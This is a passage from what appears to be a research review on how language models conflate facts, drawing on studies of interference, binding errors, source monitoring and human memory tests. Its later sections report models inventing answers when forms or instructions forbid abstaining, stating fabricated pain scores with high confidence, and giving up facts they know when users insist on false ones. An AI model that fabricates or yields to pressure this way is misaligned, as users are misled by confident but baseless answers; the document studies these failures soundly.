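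With thinking, errors fell more on questions where the model knew both facts than on other questions. Claude's errors fell by 84 per cent on the first group and 58 per cent on the second. The reductions were 77 and 65 per cent for DeepSeek, and 20 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.2. This comparison is rough because thinking also helped the models answer the separate questions, so the two groups don't contain exactly the same questions in both settings. Still, the direction matches Calderon's finding that thinking mainly helps with facts the model has encoded.

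A preference for famous names does not explain these errors, since all eight settings erred less often when the wrong scientist was the better known. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, erred on 8.2 per cent of those cases and 13.5 per cent of the rest. Hu and colleagues suspect that specific links, such as one between a person and an institution or award, compete with the decisive fact. That would still be a form of overshadowing, but the idea is untested because they could not count how often each link appeared in the training text.

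Variation between answers doesn't reveal these errors either. With Llama-3.1-8B on the scientist questions, Farquhar's entropy score distinguished wrong answers from right ones only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These conflations mostly stay the same from one answer to the next, so a detector for arbitrary answers will miss most of them.

### New facts that damage old ones

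Interference can also arise when a developer adds knowledge to a finished model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. They tested it on other facts it had known before this training. Accuracy on these reached 93 per cent while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training included only familiar facts.

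Three explanations were plausible. The model might have learned to answer whether or not it knew the fact, it might have run out of storage, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To tell these apart, the researchers taught the model which countries many made-up places were in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

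With a million new places, the realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on its old facts by 39 points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points at any scale. The model learned both sets completely. If the cause were limited storage or a habit of answering, the identifiers should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

Kaplan and colleagues then replaced one or two tokens of each realistic name with random ones, and trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind. Before this training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction.

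| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links a key, its representation of a place, to an answer. Training on a new fact changes the scores of answers for old places too:

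change in an answer's score = effect of the new answer × overlap between the two keys

When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two places in similar ways. Learning about an identifier changes the model just as strongly, but affects Milan less because the identifier's representation has little overlap with Milan's.

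The published similarities support this account only loosely. In the full version, damage depends on the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared overlap. With similarities of 0.45 for identifiers and 0.71 for realistic names, a million identifiers should interfere about 40 times as much as 10,000 names, but they interfered less. Much of the 0.45 may be similarity that all inputs share and that does no harm. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative, and it does predict the order of the four types.

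Their main fix is self-distillation. They save a copy of the model before it learns the new facts and penalise later versions for drifting from the copy's answer probabilities. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new ones. Directly limiting changes to the weights was much less effective. Updating only the attention layers kept held-out accuracy at 93 per cent, but the model learned almost none of the new facts, so this suits cases where it needs to learn only a format or style.

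Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a change like the one in overshadowing. After training on invented biographies, models gave less attention to the person's name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording, more than to questions with similar meaning. Adding a small amount of familiar material near the end of training restored much of the attention to names and reduced the errors.

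These experiments show that interference occurs, but they don't show that every resulting error is a conflation. Kaplan's accuracy figures count any wrong country for Milan as an error, whether or not it came from a similar invented place. Kaplan and colleagues also note that training may have damaged the model's ability to retrieve a fact without erasing it from the weights. Calderon's encoding test could check this.

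### Similarity in people

Similarity has the same effect on people. In 1931, the psychologists John McGeoch and William McDonald had people learn a list of adjectives and then study other material. The participants forgot more of the list after studying synonyms than after studying numbers. Both this experiment and the one with invented places vary only how much the new material resembles the old.

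Similar names can also mislead a model without further training. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 took a slightly misspelt version of a public figure's name to mean that figure 66 per cent of the time. It claimed to know only 3 to 5 per cent of the unfamiliar control names. Treating a near-match as a typing error is usually helpful, and is a conflation only when the name belongs to someone else. Schacter similarly argues that people's ability to link related episodes comes with a tendency to mix up the details of those episodes.

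Models' errors only partly resemble people's. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that in all of them, earlier items interfered with recall of later ones more than later items interfered with recall of earlier ones. People who learn word pairs usually show the opposite pattern. More than 97 per cent of the models' wrong answers showed no sign of doubt.

### Mix-ups within a prompt

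Those 39 models were recalling items from the prompt, so their weights didn't need to contain the facts. To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to connect Ann with pie and Pete with jam, which researchers call binding. A model also needs binding to keep track of who said what in a conversation.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) identified three ways models retrieve a word that was paired with another in a list. A model can find the word by its position in the list, by the other word in the pair, or by a direct pointer to it. To distinguish these mechanisms, the researchers ran a model on two prompts and copied part of its internal state from one run to the other.

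In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The experiment copies the model's internal state from the second prompt into the first. If the model retrieves by position, it then answers "jam", because Joe's jam is second in the first list. If it retrieves by paired word, it answers "ale", because Ann loves ale there. If it uses a pointer to the second prompt's answer, it answers "pie".

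All nine models they studied used a mixture. In one test, Gemma-2-2B read lists of 20 groups, each linking three items instead of two. Position worked well for groups at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. There, the position signal spread over neighbouring groups, and the model often chose an item from a group close to the one indicated. These answers followed deliberate changes to the model's state, but they suggest why, in an ordinary mix-up, a model might give one person a neighbour's attribute.

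Some of the clearest evidence of interference in prompts comes from tests that repeatedly change a variable's value and then ask for the current one. When Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Context Changes*, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors gave an old value of the right variable. The model was almost always right when a prompt of the same length contained no old values, so the old values caused the errors, not the length. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that wrong answers came from further back in the list as updates accumulated. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), accuracy on such tasks falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of old values, much as overshadowing rises with the logarithm of popularity.

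Large recent models handle simple updates well but can fail on long, complicated records. Guo and colleagues gave two of them logs of 2,048 operations. GPT-5.6 Sol reported the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Nine of Opus's other attempts ran out of space. Both models were right in all 40 cases when the prompt stated the final situation directly.

Giving a variable's old value isn't quite a conflation by this report's definition, because the value belongs to the right variable at the wrong time. But models can also give another variable's value. When Guo and colleagues put an update to a second variable near the question and didn't repeat the old value, Qwen made each error in roughly 16 per cent of cases.

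### Reading the right value on error trials

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that gives a wrong value still has the right one inside it. Each prompt assigns a word to one key and a different word to a second key, with filler text after each. The model must then give the first key's word. The paper separates gating errors, in which the model doesn't answer with any candidate word, from binding errors, in which it picks the wrong candidate.

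The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right word from the model's internal state. It identified the right word in 74 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's binding errors with 256 tokens of filler, compared with about 2 per cent by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct pairing every 128 tokens raised the same model's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

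The two results come from different conditions, so they don't establish that the repetition let the model output a value it already held. At 512 tokens the probe's success had already fallen to 39 per cent, and the paper gives no figure for 1,024. The repetition also puts the known answer close to the question, so it shows that the model can use a nearby answer but doesn't show whether it could recover a distant one. The repetition did not help Llama-3.2-3B on a harder version with 2,048 tokens, where the model had mostly stopped answering with candidate words.

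Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, ran a stricter test. They gave 16 models eight random pairings of names and tasks, new in every trial, so the models could not have learned them in training. When the models made errors, the probe succeeded about 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight tasks. Its success ranged from chance to 65 per cent, so 74 per cent looks like a favourable case.

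They also tried to correct errors without using the known answer, by shifting the model's internal state towards the probe's choice when the probe and the model disagreed. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 points on average. In a separate test on six models, restating the probe's choice before the question raised accuracy by 20 points on average, while restating a wrong pairing lowered it. The correct value could therefore be read from the internal state and sometimes used to correct the answer. However, shifting the internal state also made between 3 and 36 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

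### One mechanism or two?

Whether a model mixes up facts in its weights or in the prompt, several candidates partly match the question, and the detail that should separate them has too little influence. Huang and Dang found reduced attention to the distinguishing word or name, and Guo found more attention to old values than to the current one. Redirecting that attention corrected most old-value errors on direct questions about the current value.

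But the two kinds of error respond to different changes. Adding the profiles to the prompt removed nearly all the errors about scientists, even though it gave the models more details to mix up. In the binding tasks, the prompt already contained everything needed. Fine-tuning can also damage stored facts for as long as the new weights are in use, whereas a model that mixes up facts in the prompt keeps the same weights. Developers can limit the damage from fine-tuning with self-distillation, and users can often correct a mix-up of facts in the prompt by restating the right pairing near the question.

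The most likely explanation is that similar candidates compete in both cases when the model answers. Training probably adds a second problem by altering old facts as it adds new ones. None of these studies tested whether the same components cause both kinds of error. Researchers could test this by disabling the attention heads that promote old values in a small open model and checking whether the model also confuses similar people less often.

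### Conflation and recall failure

Many conflations are recall failures. The models in Hu's study had often encoded both decisive facts and still chose the wrong scientist, and some conflations may even produce the same internal signature as correct recall. But a model can also conflate facts because of a knowledge gap. If it has never encoded an African machine-learning researcher and answers "Yoshua Bengio" when asked for one, it is still drawing on a fact about something else, and neither thinking nor CoDA can supply the missing name. A model can also fail to recall a fact it has encoded and make up an answer instead of taking one from another fact.

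Conflation is better as a description of the wrong answer than as a cause alongside recall failure and knowledge gaps. Interference is a better candidate for a cause because researchers can add or remove a competing fact and measure how the error rate changes. They have done this with artificial training text, invented places and updated values. For ordinary facts in a trained model, they can't remove the better-known competing fact from the weights, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show that this fact caused the error.

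## Human memory tests given to language models

Some researchers have borrowed tests from memory research, as well as ideas such as interference. They give models the word lists and source-judgment tasks that psychologists give to people. These tests are the most direct check of the analogy between models and people, because they show whether both make the same errors under similar conditions.

Questions about sources need to be adapted for language models because "source" can mean several things. Suppose a model names the architect of a town hall and the user asks where the name came from. The user may be asking who first mentioned it in the conversation, whether the model took it from a document in the prompt or from its weights, or which book or web page in the training text stated it. A model could answer one of these questions well and the others badly, because each depends on different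 information.

### Who supplied the word?

For *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard gave six open models a word-pair task much like the one Garrison and colleagues gave to young adults. On half the trials, the model received a complete pair and had to copy the second word. On the other half, it received only the first word and had to make up a second. It then judged whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. The models were Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, each in two versions, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

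In the first experiment, the model judged each word right after writing it. All six models recognised all their own words. That takes little memory, because the model only has to look back to see whether the pair it received was complete. Accuracy on supplied words varied much more. When the steps came in separate messages, Llama 3.3 identified all the supplied words correctly, but Gemma 3 12B identified 48 per cent. Since Gemma called about half of the supplied words its own, its perfect score on its own words partly reflects a tendency to answer "internal".

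Many errors on supplied words began as copying errors. When all the steps were in one reply, Gemma 3 12B replaced 63 per cent of the supplied words with other words. Calling such a replacement "internal" is arguably correct, because the model made it up.

The second experiment added a delay, and no model was perfect any longer. Each model completed a block of 10 or 20 pairs before judging any of them, and in half of the runs it was told after each response whether it had done the task correctly.

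| Condition | Supplied words judged correctly (%) | Own words judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3 | 38.5 |
| Feedback | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Without feedback, the models seem to have been good at recognising supplied words. But they also called 62 per cent of their own words "external", so much of that success came from favouring one answer. Psychologists separate such a bias from real discrimination with a measure called d′:

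d′ = z(share of own words called internal) − z(share of supplied words called internal)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means the model can't distinguish the two kinds of word. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 0.4 without feedback and 0.3 with it. On average, feedback removed the bias without helping the models tell the words apart.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the shorter runs, Llama 3.3 had a d′ of 2.0 without feedback and 2.3 with it, while most of the others were close to 0 without feedback. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95 with feedback, meaning it systematically gave the wrong answer. Feedback also made models more likely to miscopy supplied words.

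People showed the same bias in Garrison's experiment. Ranjan and colleagues see the models' results as consistent with the source monitoring framework. But the models had no perceptual detail to use, and most barely distinguished the two kinds of word. A preference for answering "external" explains the result more simply. That preference isn't stable, since the errors in the first experiment were all in the opposite direction.

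The models' confidence also partly matched people's. People doing this task can be as certain about wrong source judgments as about right ones, at least for words they produced themselves. After the delay, the models' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right and depended mainly on which model was answering. Closely related words encourage false memories in people, but the models copied related pairs slightly more accurately.

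Models may fail at this even with the conversation in their prompt because they had to copy every supplied word into their own replies. A model therefore has to check whether the word appeared in the user's message too. The context length, the amount of text a model can receive at once, may also have been too short. The researchers left it at the software's default, and if the conversations were longer than that, the earliest pairs would have dropped out of the prompt and the models would have had to guess. Repeating the experiment with a longer limit would settle this, and stronger models would be worth including too.

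### Disowning an inserted word

A model can also judge whether it meant to say something. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by asking Claude to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then replacing its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually called it an accident.

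Claude could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and noticing that "bread" was an unlikely response. To test whether Claude also used its own earlier computation, Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity for "bread" and added it to Claude's activity before the inserted word. Claude then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern only after the inserted word, while Claude read the question about it, did not have a similar effect.

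The timing matters because both versions gave Claude the same added pattern for bread, and only a pattern added before the reply could pass for an intention to say the word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. This result doesn't show that Claude keeps a record of what it meant to say. The added pattern may have worked like an earlier mention of bread, making the word seem a more natural response when Claude looked back. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between rereading the text and consulting a stored intention.

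The word-pair task doesn't cover this form of reality monitoring. The inserted word appeared in Claude's own turn, so a model relying only on position in the conversation would have accepted it every time.

In a related experiment, Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this experiment with large open models. These models could often detect that something unusual had happened without identifying it, and they tended to guess common, concrete concepts.

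### Words that were never on the list

The false memory of "needle" after hearing "thread" and "haystack" comes from a test named after the psychologists James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott. Another list in the test includes "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" but not "sleep". People say these missing words, called lures, were on the list about 55 to 70 per cent of the time.

Researchers who gave this test to language models reached conflicting conclusions. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, put 12 lists in the first message and then asked about 168 words one at a time. The larger models rejected nearly every lure. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, gave GPT-4.1 eight lists. It accepted 11.4 per cent of lures and 5.3 per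 cent of other words that weren't on the lists. The researchers call this result highly consistent with the human effect, but it is far weaker. Two smaller models they also tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every lure, so size alone doesn't explain which models accept them.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tested an embedding model rather than a chatbot. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program counted a word as recognised if its numbers were similar enough to those of the studied list. At a threshold strict enough to exclude all unrelated words, the program still accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3 per cent), which is close to the human rate.

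The same team's follow-up, *The Price of Meaning* (2026), explains why. Suppose the program gives each word x a score f(x) that is a weighted sum of its numbers, and that the lure c lies exactly at a weighted average of the studied words x₁ … xₙ, with weights aᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1. Then:

f(c) = a₁f(x₁) + … + aₙf(xₙ) ≥ the lowest f(xᵢ)

"Sleep" is close to the average of "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", which is why those words suggest it. If a lure were exactly the average of the studied words, any threshold low enough to accept all of them would also accept the lure. Real lures are only near the average, so they are certain to be accepted only if the studied words pass the threshold by a clear margin. Some lists can't have met this condition, since the program rejected ten lures.

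The close match with people is partly luck, since a second embedding model, MiniLM, accepted only 20.8 per cent of lures in a similar test. The mathematics still shows how organising words by meaning can produce false recognition without any fault in the system.

Ray Barman and colleagues also gave all 24 lists to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and asked whether each lure had been in the list. The model never answered yes. They attribute this to explicit reasoning, but the model only had to answer yes or no. They also give a simpler explanation, that the exact words were still in the model's prompt.

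| Study | System | Exact list available? | Lures accepted (%) | Unrelated words accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 20.2 | 0 |
| | Gemma 2 27B | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 6.8 | 0 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Qwen2 7B | Yes | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| | Qwen2 72B | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Yes | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Ray Barman and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0 | – |
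| Ray Barman and colleagues | Embedding similarity | No | 58.3 | 0 |

Most of the conflict disappears once the table separates systems that can consult the exact list from those that can't. The embedding program compared each word with the average of the list, which discards the individual words. People don't have the list in front of them either. A chat model does, so its test is closer to an open-book exam. Qwen2 7B made many errors, but it accepted unrelated words as often as related ones, so these are not false memories of the human kind. Gemma 2 9B's errors do look like the human effect, so related words can mislead a small model even when it has the list.

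The comparison is still between different systems. A better test would be to give one chat model the lists, replace them in the prompt with a summary, and then ask about the lures. If the explanation is right, the model should start to accept "sleep" as a word from the lists.

### Readable but still wrong

Having the text in the prompt doesn't always prevent errors. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 lists that paired invented objects and locations, then asked whether particular pairs had appeared, including some new combinations of the same items. The model wrongly accepted 16.9 per cent of the new combinations when each object and location had appeared in only one pair, and 52.5 per cent when each had appeared in 20. It recognised at least 97 per cent of the real pairs in both cases.

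Psychologists call this the fan effect, in which people have more trouble retrieving a fact about something the more facts they have learned about it. A standard computer model of human memory, ACT-R, explains it by weakening each link as the number of links grows:

strength of a link = S − ln(number of links)

S is the maximum strength. Cao and colleagues see a close match with such models, but their measurements fit this formula only partly. They compared the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to the answers "old" and "new". As the number of links rose, the evidence for real pairs grew slightly stronger. The errors came from new combinations, which looked increasingly familiar. This pattern resembles the binding errors that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied more than it resembles forgetting.

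It also suggests why models do so well with the false-memory lists. A model can reject "sleep" just by detecting that the word isn't there, but to reject a new combination, it has to find two words that are both there and detect that they never appeared together. The word-pair task similarly requires the model to connect a word with the person or program that supplied it.

In a test by Ray Barman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B retrieved a fact from its prompt almost perfectly when there were fewer than 100 similar facts, but almost never when there were more than 200. Embedding searches got worse gradually as similar facts accumulated, which is more like human forgetting.

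### Forgetting in a different way

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks ranged from repeating digits to describing routes on a memorised map. The models were nearly perfect on all ten. People could repeat about seven digits on average, and every model could repeat 20. De Langis and colleagues found that models' recall drops more than people's when the digits must be repeated backwards. Most of their models could repeat over 50 digits forwards but only 11 to 20 backwards, while people drop from about seven to five.

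Near-perfect scores leave few errors to compare, so Wang and colleagues tried to make the models forget. They first told the models to imitate a person with limited memory, which had little effect on most tasks. They then built a system in which the model could save only four short notes and had to answer from those alone. This brought its scores closer to human scores, especially on tasks such as repeating digits.

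Even when models scored about as well as people, they made different errors. When people got a sequence of digits wrong, their answer had the correct length 55 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for models told to imitate people. One of these models wrote 67268827499 instead of 67260827499, changing a single digit in the middle, which people rarely do. Models working from notes tended to stop early, for example writing 31034 for 31034131.

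The same difference appears in how often a wrong digit was followed by another wrong one: 71 per cent of the time for people, 56 per cent for the imitating models and 94 per cent for the models with notes. People's errors come in runs because losing one's place usually affects several digits. The imitating models' errors were more scattered, and the models with notes got whole stretches wrong.

These errors need different interpretations, which comparing scores alone would not reveal. The imitating models still had access to the digits, so their wrong answers show what they produce when asked to seem forgetful, not how their memory fails. Showing GPT-5.4 real answers from people made its scores more like people's only if the answers came from the same task, which also suggests that it was imitating a particular pattern. The models with notes did lose information, but what they lost depended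 on how they had summarised it.

### From the prompt or from the weights?

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models attribute answers to the prompt or to their weights. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?" and then named the source of its answer. If the document said that the capital of France is Paris, the model answered "Paris" and named the document as its source. If the document was about melting snow, the model gave the same answer but named its own knowledge as the source.

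A model stores intermediate results for every token it processes and uses them later. To test whether the model had reread the document before naming the source, the researchers deleted the document's stored results or replaced them with those of a different document. They did this after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. None of the four models changed any of its reports, although they could quote the replacement document when asked.

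The researchers then left the document unchanged and replaced the stored results for the question and answer with those from another run. That run had the same question and answer but a different kind of document. This time every report changed to match the other run. The models were evidently relying on something left over from producing the answer.

This result parallels human source monitoring more closely than the word-pair results do. The models judged where an answer came from by traces of how they had processed it, much as people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. But the trace may show only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. The researchers also kept only runs in which the original report was the expected one, so the experiment explains how the reports arise but does not show how reliable they are in ordinary use.

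Researchers can also measure an answer's source directly instead of relying on the model's report. According to *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers can identify from a model's internal state whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights. Using the wrong source made errors considerably more likely, but the model still made many errors when it used the right one.

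It is hardest to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights when both contain the same fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested methods that estimate which parts of a prompt an answer depends on. In these cases, all of them did little better than chance at telling the two sources apart. The answer may not have a single source, because the prompt and the weights could each have been enough to produce it.

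### Which document did it come from?

When a model is asked where in the conversation a fact came from, the transcript contains the answer. When it is asked whether the fact came from the prompt or its weights, it at least has traces of its recent processing. Neither helps it identify which training document taught it a fact, because the weights hold no comparable record of those documents.

Ray Barman and colleagues describe facts in a model's weights as overlapping associations that become active together. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions, accuracy fell from 100 per cent for facts with few similar neighbours in Wikipedia to 11 per cent for those with more than 1,000. The result fits the interference experiments with invented places, but it doesn't prove that the overlap caused the errors, because facts with many neighbours may also differ in fame or subject.

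Even a correct citation may not be a memory of where the model learned something. A model could name Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* as the book that set out natural selection because many texts do, even if it learned how natural selection works mainly from school websites.

The analogy with human source errors is limited because the model has no record of where it learned the fact. A person who credits a story to the wrong newspaper may have kept some detail, such as the look of the page, that could correct the error. Hints and extra thinking can help a model recall an encoded fact, but they can't recover a source it never stored, and they may only make an invented source more convincing. Developers would have to supply the missing information, for example by training the model to cite its sources, or have the model look the fact up.

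Researchers could test this prediction on a model whose training text is public. They could choose facts that each appear in only one document, where the text doesn't name its source, and ask the model to pick that document's title from several plausible ones. If the weights hold no usable link between a fact and its source, the model should do no better than one that wasn't trained on the document.

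## Experiments on invention under pressure to answer

When a user asks for the source of a fact and the model never stored it, the model may say so or may invent a source. Which it does could depend on how much pressure it is under to answer.

In 1998, the psychologists Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed children and college students nine minutes of a film, then asked about details that weren't in it. They told one group to answer every question, guessing when in doubt, and the other to answer only when certain. On a later memory test, people who had been made to guess sometimes remembered seeing details they had made up.

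Psychologists call this the forced confabulation effect, where "confabulating" means making up an answer to a question one can't answer, even when one knows it is made up. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) pooled the laboratory studies and confirmed that forced inventions can turn into false memories. The effect seems to grow when the interviewer confirms the invention ("That's right"). It can also extend to whole events. In one study, participants watched a video of a camp counsellor falling over, heard that a prank had caused the fall, and had to describe the prank. A week later they showed no robust sign of a false memory, but after eight weeks they misremembered the prank as part of the video.

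Two of the review's findings complicate this. People who made up an answer when they could have said "I don't know" formed more false memories than people who had to answer. Their inventions may already have felt more like memories, which would explain why they offered them. The questions themselves may also mislead people, since asking what logo was on a man's shirt implies that the shirt had one.

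Researchers studying pressure on language models therefore need to ask the same question with and without the pressure. An invented answer is a forced fabrication if it disappears when the model can decline without penalty. If the model still invents an answer, the pressure was not necessary.

### Forms with no room for "unknown"

Businesses often have models fill in electronic forms that other software then reads. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what happens when a form has a field for something the model can't know. The inputs included social media posts with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but none of the replies' text. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, either in a few sentences or in one of two forms. One form accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field. The other required a sentiment from a fixed list, several themes and a representative quotation.

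| Model | Invented a reaction in prose (%) | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option (%) | Form with required fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

When fields were required, ten of the 13 models invented a reaction in every answer. For most of them, the requirement had little effect. The nine open models already invented a reaction in 91 per cent of their prose answers on average, so the required fields added only about nine points. GPT-5.5 is the one clear case of forced fabrication. It always invented a reaction when the form required one, but in prose it almost always stated that it had no replies to go on, and it chose "insufficient evidence"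 every time that option was available.

The option helped the open models much less. Only Gemma 4 26B invented reactions less often with it than in prose. Usman also ran five open models with software that blocks any token the form doesn't allow, which rules out a refusal in prose but leaves "insufficient evidence" available. In 203 trials, the models always answered the sentiment, themes and quotation fields, but they used the option 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Usman concludes that they avoid the option when choosing it would mean giving up an answer. The counts also fit another possible explanation, which is that thousands of likes make "positive" a likely continuation, while nothing in the post suggests a level of controversy.

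A second test used 20 customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment, such as "frustrated", in all 20 and invented complaints in three. It never invented a quotation, and wrote instead that none was available. These counts contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard. The sentiment field accepted only words from a list, whereas the quotation field accepted any text. On the same tickets, the model invented answers where the form gave it no way to report missing information and mostly abstained where it could, which is good evidence that the form was a cause.

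Usman counts a form as fabricated if any of the unanswerable fields contains a concrete answer, so the 100 per cent figure is the share of forms with at least one invented answer, not the share of fields.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite of GPT-5.5, inventing a reaction in about half of its prose answers but refusing all 40 times to fill in the strict form, which it said it couldn't do honestly. A stronger demand can evidently make a model refuse rather than invent. The subject also matters, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually invented the crowd's reaction but never anything about the customer. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals didn't come from general caution.

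### Instructions not to decline

The strict form in PhantomFill gave models nowhere to abstain. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) always provided a place to abstain and varied only whether the instructions permitted it. They used recordings of 51 people who held one hand in cold or warm water while reading aloud neutral sentences such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks." Seven models read a transcript of one sentence and had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10 or abstain.

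De and Pavuluri first checked that the transcripts contained no clue to the answer. They trained one simple classifier on the sound of the voices and another of the same type on the words. Given a moment of pain and one of no pain, the classifier trained on sound ranked the pair correctly 62 per cent of the time. The one trained on words was correct 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The language models could do the task when the information was there, since they correctly extracted pain ratings that speakers said aloud at least 94 per cent of the time.

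With ordinary instructions, six of the models abstained on nearly every neutral sentence. Llama 3.1 8B depended more on explicit permission, abstaining 91 per cent of the time when told that abstaining was acceptable and 58 per cent when the instructions didn't mention it. The researchers then told the models, in three different wordings, that a doctor needed a number at once and that abstaining was not an option.

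| Model | Abstained with ordinary instructions (%) | Abstained when told not to (%): average and range across wordings | Gave a confident score when told not to abstain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 97 (92–100) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 96 (90–100) | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 72 (29–100) | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 59 (14–92) | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 57 (18–100) | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 37 (29–45) | 53 |
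| Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 15 (0–45) | 76 |

GPT-5.2 abstained 18 per cent of the time with one wording of the demand and 100 per cent with another, so testing only one wording would have been badly misleading.

The last column separates tentative guesses from confident scores. When GPT-5.2 and Haiku gave a score, it was usually very low, and they reported little confidence in it. That is a reasonable response to an order to estimate, and 1 was the most common rating in the recordings. An answer that the model labels as a guess is hard to call a fabrication. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B more often stated a score with a confidence of at least 0.7. One sentence containing "10 inches" received a pain score of 10 with full confidence. Gemini is the clearer case of forced fabrication, since it abstained every time under ordinary instructions.

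The models reported the confidence figures themselves, and such reports were a poor guide to recall in the word-naming experiments by Xia and colleagues. The figures still distinguish answers that warn the reader from answers that don't here, whether or not they reflect the underlying computation.

### Users who insist

Users can press a model for a particular answer, whereas a form or an instruction only requires it to give one. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested whether models give up facts they know. For each question that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, they sent four messages in which they contradicted the answer, asserted a specific false one, insisted on it and appealed to an authority. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer for 300 of the 313 questions. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the rate fell with model size, from 90 per cent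 for the 2B version to 55 per cent for the 9B version.

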